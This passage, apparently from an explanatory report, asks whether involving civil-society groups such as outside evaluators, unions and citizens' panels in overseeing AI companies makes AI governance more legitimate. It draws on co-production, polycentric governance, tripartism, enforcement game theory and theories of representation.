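# Does sharing oversight with civil society make the governance of AI risk more legitimate?

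## Co-production, polycentric governance and legitimacy

Civil society means organisations outside both government and the AI companies, such as advocacy groups, patient groups and nonprofit research bodies. A few of them already help monitor AI risk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that several people from METR now had access much like that of its own staff. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

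Oversight is co-produced when civil society does part of the monitoring, judging or enforcing alongside a regulator or a regulated firm. The practice is older than AI, and most ideas about it come from research on sewers, schools and police patrols.

### Co-production

The word "co-production" comes from a group of political scientists at Indiana University who studied American police departments in the 1970s. They rode along on eight-hour shifts and compared large city forces with small suburban ones serving similar neighbourhoods. They found no large, centralised department that gave better, fairer or cheaper direct service. They also noticed how much police work depended on people outside the departments. Officers can do little about crime if residents don't report suspicious events quickly, much as a teacher can do little for pupils whose families don't encourage them.

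In *Crossing the Great Divide* (1996), Elinor Ostrom defined co-production as the process through which people who are not "in" the same organisation contribute the inputs to a good or service. There is usually a "regular" producer, most often a government agency. She disliked calling everyone else "clients" because the word implies that they only receive.

Her main example of success was sewerage in Brazil. During the 1980s the share of the urban population with piped water rose from 55% to 83%, but the share with a sewer connection rose only from 22% to 37%, and most of the connected households were in wealthier neighbourhoods. José Carlos de Melo, an engineer from Recife, proposed that public agencies keep building the deep trunk lines and treatment plants, while residents dig the trenches for small feeder pipes and maintain them. These pipes would run through yards or along sidewalks,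 away from heavy traffic, at about a quarter of the usual cost.

Project staff held a meeting on every block and called it off if fewer than half the households came. Residents chose the layout, which determined the price. Running pipes through backyards was cheaper but more intrusive than running them under the sidewalk. Before construction began, residents signed a petition committing them to pay the fee. The first blocks in an area could take four to six months to agree, but later ones went faster because people could see a finished system and talk to its users. More than 75,000 such connections eventually served 370,000 Brazilians. Some systems worked badly, often because of problems with the public part of the work. Medium-sized local contractors, who had a reputation to protect in the area, built better trunk lines than large firms with national political connections.

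The contrasting case came from fieldwork in Nigeria in 1991. Villages had built primary schools, which religious organisations ran. Villagers had often housed and fed the teachers and had some say over which ones stayed. In the 1970s the military government turned the mission schools into public ones. Responsibility for funding them then moved between national, state and local government, and teachers several times waited a long time for their salaries. The Ministry of Education changed its list of approved textbooks every year, so pupils could not pass their books down to the next class. Parents in one village had planned a new school latrine and were still waiting for the state government's permission to build it.

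In the two villages where parents supported the school regardless, between 82% and 94% of pupils earned the leaving certificate. In one of the other two villages, none of the 53 children registered for first grade attended between January and July 1991.

Four villages are a small sample, and all four had much the same top-down administration. The differences between them therefore reflect how much parents valued schooling and cannot show the effect of official discouragement. For that, Ostrom had to rely on a comparison with projects in Brazil, which provided a different service in a different country. The Brazilian projects are the better evidence because many of the neighbourhoods had never organised for anything until officials gave them real decisions to make.

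In Ostrom's account, the value of outside help depends on how the contributions combine. Let *G* stand for the effort of officials, *C* for the effort of citizens and *Q* for the result. Where one kind of effort can replace the other, *Q* = *aG* + *bC*, and mixing them gains nothing, so whoever produces a unit more cheaply should do the whole job. Garbage collection works like this, since a public truck can make the rounds or households can carry their waste to a depot. Where the efforts complement each other, as in *Q* = √(*GC*), either one alone yields nothing and more of one makes the other more productive. Ostrom drew curves and wrote no equations; these are simple forms with the right shape. In a note she allowed for a worse possibility, in which one side's input interferes with the other's. American schools once held this view and told parents to keep out of their children's learning.

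The distinction between substitutes and complements applies fairly directly to oversight. A nonprofit that repeats a test the regulator has already run is a substitute for the regulator, and only its price matters. A nonprofit is a complement if employees who would not talk to an inspector will talk to it.

Complementarity was one of four conditions that, in her view, make co-production more likely to do better than officials or citizens working alone. Both sides also need legal room to act, which the Nigerian parents with their latrine did not have. Each side must be able to commit itself credibly, so that neither reduces its effort when the other does more. In Brazil the signed petition provided this commitment, at least in cities where the agency treated it as binding on itself too. Finally, both sides need incentives, though a regular open meeting where officials and residents get to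 know each other may be enough.

Oversight differs from a sewer in two ways. The residents who dug the trenches got a sewer out of it, but a nonprofit that tests an AI model gets no comparable return, so somebody has to pay its staff. The water agency and the residents also both wanted a sewer that worked, whereas a company under scrutiny may prefer that its monitors find nothing, and credible commitment is harder to achieve between parties with opposed interests. Ostrom's conditions therefore fit cooperation between civil society and a regulator better than cooperation between civil society and the regulated firm, which is the kind that AI companies have set up.

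### Two other meanings of the word

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, uses "co-production" in a different sense from Ostrom. In *States of Knowledge* (2004), she argued that the ways people know the world and the ways they choose to live in it form together. A government that sets a "safe" level of exposure to a chemical settles a scientific question and at the same time decides who must bear which risk. On this view, every test for dangerous capabilities in an AI model is co-production, even one that a company runs in private. While people can adopt or decline co-production in Ostrom's sense, Jasanoff's term describes how knowledge and social order always develop. Her account is a useful reminder here that the choice of what to measure is already partly political.

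Researchers on participatory AI design use "co-production" in a third sense, to mean building AI systems together with the people they will affect. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes a development process in five phases, from "co-framing" the problem to "co-maintenance" after release. Citizens would share in decisions throughout, and communities would have veto rights. The proposal rests on a literature review and four workshops in Montréal with twenty participants, five of them from civil society, so it is better read as a design than as a finding. Participants said they could keep up monthly meetings only if the budget covered childcare and travel, and the researchers warned that engagement without such funding becomes tokenistic. Co-design and co-produced oversight can also conflict, because a group that helped build a system is poorly placed to judge it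 afterwards.

### Why several centres might do better than one

Ostrom thought that legal room, credible commitment and incentives were more likely in a polycentric political system than in a centralised one. The term "polycentric" goes back to Michael Polanyi, who used it in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) to describe order that arises when many elements adjust to one another under general rules, without anyone directing them.

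Vincent Ostrom, Elinor's husband, brought the idea to the study of government in a 1961 article with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren. American reformers saw chaos in the overlapping cities, counties and special districts of metropolitan areas, and wanted to replace them with a single authority, nicknamed Gargantua. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren argued that many formally independent centres of decision may still work as a system, to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts, cooperate and settle disputes. Whether any particular set of centres does so was, they wrote, an empirical question. They objected that Gargantua's long chains of command make it slow to respond to small groups of residents, who might wait two or three years for a sidewalk even where they were paying for it themselves.

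In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) restated the conditions under which a polycentric system performs efficiently. Its units must match the scale of the problems they handle, they must be able to cooperate where all of them gain, and another body must be available to deal with the conflicts that remain. He also conceded that the 1961 article had seriously neglected Polanyi's insistence on a general system of rules. By these standards, a dozen independent monitors with no common rules and no body to take disputes to are not yet a polycentric system.

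The empirical support comes mostly from local services. Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, reviewed a study of police in 80 metropolitan areas. Departments rarely duplicated each other's services to the same citizens, and the most efficient producers got more output from given inputs in areas with many producers. She then applied the idea to climate policy. She claimed that polycentric systems let people monitor each other and learn from each other's trials, and let larger units step in against free riders and "local tyrants".

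For oversight, the most important of these advantages is that other overseers can notice when one of them makes an honest mistake or grows too comfortable with a firm, which nobody can do when a single overseer has sole charge. Elinor Ostrom suggested in 1996 that overlapping units could guard against arrangements that had become "too cozy". She also doubted the usual remedy for corruption, a strict wall between officials and the public, arguing that corruption thrives behind closed doors.

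How much a second monitor helps depends on how often it misses the same faults as the first. If each of two monitors misses a given fault with probability *m*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss it is *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*). With *m* at 30%, two independent monitors miss 9% of such faults. At a correlation of 0.5 they miss 19.5%, and at a correlation of 1 the second monitor adds nothing. Monitors who read the same company documents, hire from the same small pool of specialists or depend on the same donors tend to miss the same things. A second monitor also adds false alarms. If each of two independent monitors wrongly raises the alarm in 10% of sound cases, at least one of them does so in 19%.

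Ostrom herself also cautioned that having many bodies work on one problem could lead to inconsistent policies, inadequate certification, gaming of the system and free riding. In *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance*, Elizabeth Baldwin, Andreas Thiel and colleagues observed that polycentric governance "is often assumed to be effective", and they looked for the gaps in the evidence. Police departments in neighbouring suburbs also faced voters who could compare them, whereas few people can compare two evaluators of an AI model.

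### Legitimacy, perceived and deserved

An authority has perceived legitimacy when people accept it as rightful. The sociologist Max Weber wrote about legitimacy as a belief in this sense, and researchers can measure it with surveys. An authority has normative legitimacy when it deserves that acceptance, which surveys cannot settle because the answer depends on an argument about fairness, consent and results. An authority can have either kind without the other. People may widely trust a certification scheme that has a reassuring logo but no inspectors, and a town may hate a careful inspectorate that has just closed its largest employer.

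Acceptance has practical value whether or not an authority has earned it. Ostrom pointed out that enforcement costs much less when citizens approve of a policy and believe that officials enforce it fairly. Officials and companies therefore have a good reason to want public trust, but also a reason to look for easier ways to get it than by deserving it.

Political scientists who study the European Union draw a second set of distinctions, based on where legitimacy comes from. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from who has a say in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from how good the results are. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from how fairly, openly and accountably institutions make their decisions. She argued that good results may make up for a weak public voice, and a strong public voice for disappointing results. Good procedure,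 in her account, adds little legitimacy of its own, but corrupt or secretive procedure undermines the other two kinds.

For a monitoring body, input legitimacy depends on who chose the monitors and whom they speak for. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether outsiders can follow how the monitors reached their verdict, and output legitimacy on whether the monitors find real dangers and whether anyone acts on what they find. Each has a perceived and a normative version, since the public may misjudge any of them.

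An oversight arrangement can strengthen one kind of legitimacy while weakening another, as METR's work at Anthropic did. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence that outsiders normally cannot see, which ought to make its judgement better informed and so increase output legitimacy. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Throughput legitimacy still suffered, because readers could not retrace the reasoning. This loss matters more because, by METR's own account, much of the redacted evidence had several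 plausible interpretations.

### Accountability and three ways to fail

In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum: the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the common use of the word as a loose synonym for good conduct. A company that posts a safety report on its website is transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody can question the report and the company may face consequences for its answer. For Bovens the possibility of a sanction is enough, even if nobody ever imposes one.

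In co-produced oversight, the monitor is part of a forum to which the company explains itself, but it is also an actor with its own duties, and it should have to explain a missed danger to someone. The public may not be the forum that learns the most. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for instance, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives Transluce's complete findings, while everyone else gets a version to which OpenAI may have requested redactions.

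Sharing oversight can go wrong in three ways, which need separate names because their remedies differ. One is capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. Bribery can cause capture, but so can dependence on the firm for money or access, or a long acquaintance in which the overseer comes to see problems as the firm does. Agreement with a firm doesn't prove capture, since the firm may be right. The evidence has to come from a pattern, such as findings that soften when the overseer's contract is up for renewal.

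Accountability is diluted when so many bodies share a task that none of them has to answer for its failure. For example, a regulator may say it relied on an auditor, the auditor that it relied on a nonprofit, and the nonprofit that it relied on the company's documents. All of these accounts may be true, and then, in Bovens's terms, no forum can single out an actor to question. This can happen even when every monitor is honest and competent. The legal scholar Julia Black made it a central problem in her work on polycentric regulation.

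Symbolic participation gives the appearance of consent but cannot change the decision. Participation is real if the outcome could have been different had the participants held a different view, so people who argue their case and lose a fair vote have still taken part. Ostrom treated the block meetings in Brazil as real participation because residents decided the layout and the price. She contrasted them with programmes that encouraged citizens to petition others for services, which she judged disappointing. In one respect, symbolic participation is nearly the opposite of capture, because a symbolic participant may be fully independent but powerless, while a captured monitor may hold real power and misuse it.

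Each failure tends to arise at particular stages of shared oversight. First, the law or a contract has to give a third party some standing between regulator and firm, as in tripartism, where public interest groups hold powers alongside both. Someone then selects the monitoring organisations, which also determines whose concerns will count. The monitors get access to some things and not others, and permission to publish some of what they find. A government, a foundation or the firm itself pays their salaries. A firm or regulator that receives their findings may or may not change its conduct. If harm still follows, someone should have to answer for it. Finally, the public judges the oversight, and its judgement may depend on the quality of that oversight or on other things, such as how much people already trusted the company.

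## How a third party can change the relation between regulator and firm

Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, made the best-known case for putting a third party between regulator and firm. They published it as an article, *Tripartism* (1991), and then as a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They started from the problem that regulation works best when inspectors and firms cooperate, but the conditions that allow cooperation also make it easier for firms to win inspectors over.

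Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian regulators. Agencies tended to cooperate with firms rather than prosecute them when they oversaw few firms or a single industry, when the same inspectors kept returning to the same firms, and when many inspectors had once worked in the industry. Over time, each side learns whether it can trust the other, including whether the other will keep a corrupt bargain. Ayres and Braithwaite noted that police corruption is more likely in the squads that deal with gambling, prostitution and drugs, where officers meet the same offenders for years, than among officers who pursue burglars. The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors and narrow their discretion, but both also make cooperation harder.

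### The enforcement game

The political scientist John Scholz had already modelled enforcement as a game between a regulator and a firm whose factory emits sulphur. The regulator can be flexible and overlook technical violations, or it can enforce every rule strictly. The firm can cooperate, cutting emissions by whatever method works best, or evade the rules. Scholz gave each of the four combinations illustrative payoffs, measured in tons of sulphur removed and the firm's yearly costs, including penalties.

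| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm pays the $4 million when it has invested in a cleaner process and the regulator still demands the scrubber that the rules prescribe. Whether or not the regulator is strict, the firm saves $1 million by evading. Strict enforcement removes another 25 tons in either case, so the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they deal with each other only once, neither cooperates, and they end up removing 75 tons at a cost of $3 million when they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

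Repeated encounters can make cooperation worthwhile for both sides. The regulator starts out flexible, turns strict when the firm evades, and becomes flexible again once the firm cooperates. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next year's money relative to this year's, which is lower if the firm is impatient or doubts that it will meet the regulator again. A firm that starts evading permanently saves $1 million in the first year and pays an extra $1 million in every later year, losses worth $δ/(1 − δ) million today. When δ is above one half, these losses outweigh the saving, so the firm cooperates.

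Ayres and Braithwaite then added capture. In their model, lobbying makes the regulator care about the firm's payoff as well as its own, so it maximises α times the firm's payoff plus (1 − α) times its own. At α = 0 the regulator ignores the firm's payoff, and at α = 1 their interests are identical. Scholz's payoffs are evenly spaced, so each side's outcomes can be scored from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. Punishing an evading firm gives the regulator 2. Leaving the firm alone gives it 1 + 3α, because the regulator gets its own worst outcome and the firm gets its best. Once α passes one third, the regulator stops punishing and the firm can evade freely.

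Some sympathy for the firm can also do good. A regulator with no sympathy gains by demanding the pointless scrubber from a cooperative firm, which scores 4 against 3 for staying flexible. With sympathy, the demand is worth only 4 − 3α, and on Scholz's figures the regulator stops making it once α passes one third. Ayres and Braithwaite called this "efficient capture" and welcomed it, though "capture" is a stretch, since an official who weighs a firm's costs fairly isn't serving the firm. The threshold for letting cheats off is also one third on these figures, so a regulator sympathetic enough to stop making pointless demands of honest firms is also sympathetic enough to let cheats off. With other payoffs the thresholds differ, and moderate sympathy may do good before stronger sympathy does harm. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a professional culture that would preserve the benefit and prevent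 the harm, in which colleagues disapprove of both unreasonable inspectors and inspectors who sell out.

### What the third party changes

Tripartism, as they defined it, gives a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a place in negotiations between regulator and firm, and the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. In a unionised factory, the simplest case, elected safety representatives would accompany the inspector, ask questions at the closing meeting and receive the report. If the inspector failed to prosecute, or to shut down a dangerous machine, the representatives could pursue the matter themselves. Most Australian states had recently reformed their workplace safety laws along these lines.

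Giving private parties standing to enforce public law is an old practice. English law relied heavily on private prosecutors in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. The US Congress later revived private enforcement for fraud against the federal treasury, which led to a rush of cases against defence contractors.

A group with these powers can punish both a firm that evades the law and a regulator who lets it off, which makes capture more expensive. Suppose the firm must spend *L* to win over one overseer thoroughly enough that it tolerates evasion. With a regulator and *N* groups, all able to enforce the law, the firm must spend (*N* + 1)*L*, because any overseer who holds out can bring the case. Its gain from evading stays the same. Some activists also cannot be bribed, and if one of them is an overseer, any money spent on the others is wasted. Ayres and Braithwaite asked what company would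 be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner.

A third party also makes it easier for a regulator to be strict without damaging its relationship with the firm. An inspector can point out that the third party will go to court if the agency does nothing, so the firm has less reason to resent the inspector for a fine. Even without tripartism, regulators who wanted to get tough often leaked information to campaigners who would press them to act.

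The two authors hoped that groups would rarely sue. American campaigners had spent two decades in court fighting for rules that left regulators little discretion, and the result was paralysis on difficult questions. A group that helps to negotiate a settlement has less reason to challenge it later. It still needs the right to sue, because otherwise the regulator and the firm can ignore what it says in negotiations.

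Outside evaluators of frontier AI have only some of these powers. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic gives it much of the information and something like a seat at the table, but only a legislature or the courts can grant standing to enforce a public law. Many such arrangements also have no regulator, though Scott observes in *The Regulatory State and Beyond* that the state is one of the central organising concepts in Braithwaite's work. If a firm and an evaluator have only a contract with each other, neither can impose a legal penalty when the evaluator finds something wrong.

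### Zealous groups and the guardians' guardians

Ayres and Braithwaite's greatest worry about their own proposal was that some groups would prefer a fight to a settlement. A union leader may win more votes with a glorious defeat than with a quiet settlement, and an environmental group may lose donors if it becomes conciliatory. Scholz had also found, across 34 American states, that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite gave this finding little weight. Scholz had measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, which may rise because enforcement is poor, and the right to file a complaint is much weaker than the right to take part in negotiations.

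They argued that zeal comes largely from exclusion. If officials consult a group once and then lock it out, the group does best to grab whatever it can. Weak groups, as the scholar Joel Rogers put it, discount their future interests "since they may not have a future". Ignorance makes this worse, because a group that cannot tell honest firms from cheats will sometimes attack the honest ones and spare the cheats, and both errors reduce a firm's reward for honesty.

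This argument works only if the group expects to deal with the firm again. In a single encounter, strictness gives the better result whatever the firm does, so even a fully informed group would choose it too. A group with a permanent seat has a reason to maintain cooperation with the firm that a group invited for a single review lacks.

Groups may also demand more than the law requires. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that firms already bargain for less than it requires, so the two demands partly cancel out. A group would move the outcome further from the law only if it started more than twice as far above the legal standard as the firm started below it. If the outcome is a simple average of the three parties' positions, the threshold is two and a half times. The group would also need as much power as the firm, and few groups can match a large firm.

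The limited field evidence available pointed to the opposite problem. Joseph Rees had studied American building sites where joint committees of workers and managers took over much of the safety inspection. The committees settled most matters quickly without consulting the rules. But in serious disagreements, some managers announced what the rules required, and the workers deferred to them.

Someone also has to watch the group, since its leaders can be bought too. If each overseer needs another above it, there is no end to the overseers required. Ayres and Braithwaite took a solution from economics, where even a monopolist in a "contestable" market keeps prices low because high prices would attract a competitor. Guardianship is contestable in the same way if a captured leader can lose office to a rival within the group, or a captured group can lose its seat to another group.

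One of the two had run the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which had the resources to sit on only about fifty of the committees that write product standards. It declined some invitations but still asked for those committees' drafts and minutes, and the standards body knew that the federation would find out about any bad deal and make trouble.

They acknowledged a weakness in their analogy, since few real markets are contestable and several studies of American airlines had rejected the theory's predictions. The political scientist Ross Cheit took the opposite view of public interest groups, arguing that it matters who actually participates, not who could. Contestability also depends on open information. A rival cannot show that an evaluator has become too lenient if only that evaluator has seen the evidence, which is usually the case when a company redacts a report on its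 AI models.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes letting private regulators oversee AI companies while the state keeps final responsibility. Its central condition is that governments are willing to regulate the private regulators and that they pay for the expertise to do it. It cites credit rating agencies as a warning, because the law deliberately shielded them from liability for mistaken ratings and no government body formally supervised them.

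Other critics doubted that a new participant would solve the problem of capture. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a reply to the book, objected that Ayres and Braithwaite had underestimated how subtly interest groups exert influence. Similar disagreements have arisen over AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast innovation, regulators who know less than the firms, and concentrated resources as conditions that favour capture, and finds all of them in AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats capture as one reason to avoid a central AI regulator, since a single agency gives every powerful lobby, including licensed professions, one place to press for rules that slow AI down. Tripartism keeps the agency and relies on open bargaining to expose such pressure, which is reasonable only if the participating group is not itself one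 of the lobbies.

Few researchers have tested any of this directly. In *Responsive regulation in practice*, van der Heijden (2020) searched more than a thousand articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book and found 24 cases in which researchers had observed how its ideas performed. Only two involved tripartism. Across all 24 cases, the book's strategies did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six, and in the other ten the result depended on how officials applied them. Ayres and Braithwaite had described their argument as purely theoretical and asked for trials.

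### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when a third party would change a firm's decision. Suppose evading a rule saves a firm 10, the fine is 40, and the regulator detects evasion with probability 0.15. The expected fine is 0.15 × 40 = 6, which is less than the firm saves, so it evades the rule.

Suppose a monitor is added with the same chance of detection, and its successes and failures are independent of the regulator's. Both miss the evasion with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so at least one catches it with probability 0.2775. The expected fine rises to 11.1, and the firm complies. In general, the expected fine is *aF*[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)], where *p* and *q* are the two chances of detection, *F* is the fine and *a* is the share of findings that lead to a fine.

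| Arrangement | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | 0.15 | 6 | evades |
| Independent monitor added | 0.2775 | 11.1 | complies |
| Monitor sees only what the regulator sees | 0.15 | 6 | evades |
| Independent monitor, 80% of all findings acted on | 0.222 | 8.9 | evades |
| Regulator captured, monitor sues alone | 0.15 | 6 | evades |

A monitor that relies on the regulator's own evidence does not change the firm's calculation. Even a monitor that only partly duplicates the regulator can be of little use. Under the earlier formula for correlated misses, the expected fine falls below 10 once the correlation between the regulator's and the monitor's misses exceeds about 0.22.

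Follow-up matters just as much. With two independent overseers, about 90% of findings must lead to a fine (10/11.1), or evasion becomes profitable again. If the regulator always acts on its own findings, only 78% of the monitor's separate findings must lead to a fine.

When the regulator is captured and does nothing, a monitor with standing to sue has to deter the firm alone, which requires a detection chance of at least 0.25, well above the regulator's original 0.15. Two independent groups with a chance of 0.15 each would also be enough, since their combined chance is about 0.28. This supports the hope that several groups are harder to defeat than one.

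### When a monitor complements the regulator

In the example, two overseers searching for the same thing are partly substitutes. The regulator catches 15% of evasions, while the monitor adds only 12.75 percentage points because the regulator has already caught some of what the monitor finds. The more the regulator detects, the less the monitor adds. But both are needed to deter the firm, which complies only once the expected fine exceeds 10.

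Finding violations and punishing them, by contrast, are strict complements. The formula multiplies them, so a monitor adds nothing if nobody acts on its reports, and a regulator with large fines adds nothing if it has no evidence. The strongest partnerships pair overseers with different abilities. Ayres and Braithwaite gave the example of an American nursing home that promises an inspector it will stop serving cold food. The inspector comes back in a year, but the residents eat there every day and know whether the home has kept its promise. If it hasn't, the inspector can impose the penalty.

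*Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* makes the point more generally for American law. Overlapping enforcement can correct errors and pool information if the enforcers are diverse, although scholars usually treat public and private enforcers as substitutes. A larger fine can also substitute for a monitor. If the fine were 67 instead of 40, the regulator in the example could deter the firm alone. Monitors are therefore most valuable where the law caps fines or where the firm could not pay a large enough fine.

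The regulator may also do less once a monitor arrives. In the example, its detection rate can fall from 15% to about 12% before evasion becomes worthwhile again. Economic models give reasons to expect this. In Langpap (2007), *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits*, the regulator uses its full enforcement power while private lawsuits threaten only small penalties, and relies on the lawsuits more as the expected penalty rises. Feess (2024), *On the interplay of public and private law enforcement with multiple victims*, considers an agency that deliberately inspects less so that the victims of an infringement will inspect more. In that model, inspecting less achieves little because it can bring in only one additional private inspector.

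American courts have long held that Congress meant citizen suits to supplement government enforcement and to spur agencies to act (Babich, 1995, *Citizen Suits*). The evidence on their effects is mixed. *Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) found that such suits increased government monitoring but reduced government sanctions, and Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) found that they cluster in states whose own programmes are already strong.

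### What the example leaves out

The firm in the example complies only when that pays better than evading. Many real firms break rules because they misunderstand them or manage their affairs badly, and many comply even when evading would pay. Ayres and Braithwaite criticized their own game on these grounds. A monitor may help such firms more by explaining a rule than by threatening a fine, and the example's arithmetic leaves out that benefit.

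False alarms can remove a firm's reason to comply. Suppose each of the two overseers wrongly fines a compliant firm in 2% of cases. The chance that at least one does so is 3.96%, which costs the compliant firm 1.6 on average, on top of the 10 it gave up by complying. Complying then costs 11.6 in total, more than the 11.1 an evader expects to pay, so the firm evades. With an error rate of 1% each, it would still comply. Accurate oversight therefore protects compliant firms and also encourages compliance.

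Monitoring also costs money, whoever pays the monitors. Since evasion saves the firm 10, preventing it benefits society only if the harm avoided is greater than 10 plus the cost of the additional oversight. *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines* points out that a single enforcer, public or private, can avoid duplicating investigations, while competing enforcers cannot. But the profit motive may make private enforcers cheaper. The Australian state of Victoria had 14,000 workplace safety representatives and 200 government inspectors, and Ayres and Braithwaite left it to local research to determine which were better value.

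Finally, the monitor in the example wants only to catch evasion, but real monitors have other aims. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2008), in *Private v. public antitrust enforcement*, modelled the trade-off for competition law, where rival firms learn of violations sooner than the government does but are also more likely to use lawsuits to hurt competitors. Nonprofits can have other aims too. *The Private Enforcement of Environmental Law* attributes Congress's support for citizen suits to interest group politics, whatever the suits' merits. Mance (2023) described private enforcers of American environmental law as an unchecked special interest whose priorities worsen the climate crisis. If monitors choose their cases by what matters to their members or donors, the detection rate will be high for some violations and close to zero for others, and a firm that knows which violations are rarely detected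 can commit those.

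## Who is invited, and for whom they speak

Monitors have priorities of their own, so it matters who they are. Governments and AI companies often talk of consulting "civil society" as if it were one party. In *AI Governance* (2025), the French think tank Renaissance Numérique used the term for NGOs, trade unions, social movements, academics and whistleblowers. These groups have little in common beyond their distance from government and business, and their reasons for claiming a role in oversight differ.

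### Four kinds of participant

Technical nonprofits such as METR and Transluce can test AI models and interpret the results, but they seldom claim to speak for anyone. Their authority comes from competence, which other specialists can challenge by checking their work. However, technical competence is not enough to decide which dangers to test for. A nonprofit that spends a year on automated AI research and no time on how chatbots affect teenagers has set a priority on the public's behalf without being authorized to do so.

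Advocacy and membership organisations can publicise a problem, lobby and sue. Some can show whom they speak for. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. Union members pay dues, vote for their leaders and can leave. A campaign group funded by donations may have a long mailing list, but the people on it usually have no vote on what it says.

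Affected communities know about harms that designers miss. The Dutch tax authority's fraud detection system, for example, later turned out to discriminate. People wrongly flagged by such a system may notice a pattern long before an auditor does. Their claim to a seat comes from having something at stake. In 2020, a group of organisations that included the American Civil Liberties Union, Mujeres Latinas en Acción and a Chicago sex workers' group sued the facial recognition company Clearview AI under Illinois privacy law, on behalf of their own members and clients.

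It is harder to identify the people affected by AI than those affected by a factory. Renaissance Numérique gave three reasons: AI spreads across many sectors, its effects differ between regions, and each new use can harm a new group. If the danger from frontier AI is a catastrophe, everyone is affected, and no group has a better claim to a seat than another.

Citizens chosen by lot have a different kind of authority, since everyone had the same chance of selection. During its 2024 presidency of the Council of the EU, Belgium brought together about 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss the risks of AI over three weekends. Such a panel owes nothing to donors or AI companies. It can say what ordinary people think after they have had time to learn about a subject, but it cannot inspect a model.

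A lottery can also leave out small groups. The probability that a panel of *n* people drawn at random includes no one from a group with a share *s* of the population is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With 60 people, a group that is 5% of the population is missing about 5% of the time, but one that is 1% is missing about 55% of the time. Organisers can reserve places for small groups, but then they have to decide which groups get them. Many people also turn down the invitation, and those who accept may be unusually interested in politics or have more free time.

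### Representatives whom nobody elected

Most organisations that speak for the public on AI appointed themselves. Montanaro, in *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, examines the same situation elsewhere in politics, where Oxfam, Amnesty International and the musician Bono speak for people who never elected them. On most standard theories of democracy this is undemocratic, whatever good it does, because nobody authorised them and nobody can vote them out.

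The political theorist Laura Montanaro argued in a 2012 article that elections are not the only possible test of a representative's democratic standing. She distinguished the people whose interests are at stake from the people who give a representative its mandate. Oxfam, for example, speaks for the poor, but its donors are mostly people in rich countries. When the two groups differ, a representative can be perfectly accountable to the wrong one. Its democratic standing depends on whether the affected people can authorise it and hold it to account in some other way, such as by joining, protesting or publicly disowning it. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* sums up her criterion as whether representation empowers its constituency.

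A representative who comes from a community may not speak for it well. Montanaro noted that living among people, or sharing their race or gender, may help a representative communicate with them. But she had also argued that members of a community may care less about such similarities than about whether the representative keeps in touch and gets results for them.

Her test is hard to apply to frontier AI because the people at risk are the whole public. Most of them have never heard of the organisations that claim to protect them, so they can neither authorise nor disown those organisations. Technical evaluators can partly avoid this problem by claiming only to report what they find. An advocacy group that says "the public demands" something cannot avoid it this way, and opinion surveys or citizens' panels would support its claim better than its own membership does.

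### AIDS activists and the trial committees

American AIDS activists got much further into a technical field than most outsiders do. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) traces how they did it and what they lost in the process.

In the mid-1980s, AIDS activists set up "buyers clubs" to import unproven drugs. They attacked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, for denying dying people the right to take a risk. Within a few years they saw that faster approval would do little good if there were hardly any drugs to approve, so they turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for the trials. John James, a former computer programmer who edited a newsletter on AIDS treatments, had complained in 1986 that companies, bureaucrats and doctors were all represented but people with AIDS were not.

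AIDS demonstrations at the FDA in 1988 and the NIH in 1990 each drew more than 1,000 people. The protests made officials pay attention, but activists needed to understand the science to criticise the design of trials, so a core group taught themselves. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other activists. Brenda Lein went home from her first meeting with a foot-high stack of papers and understood them only after about ten readings.

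Researchers then found it hard to ignore them. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to the trials group was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later regarded Harrington as an important contributor.

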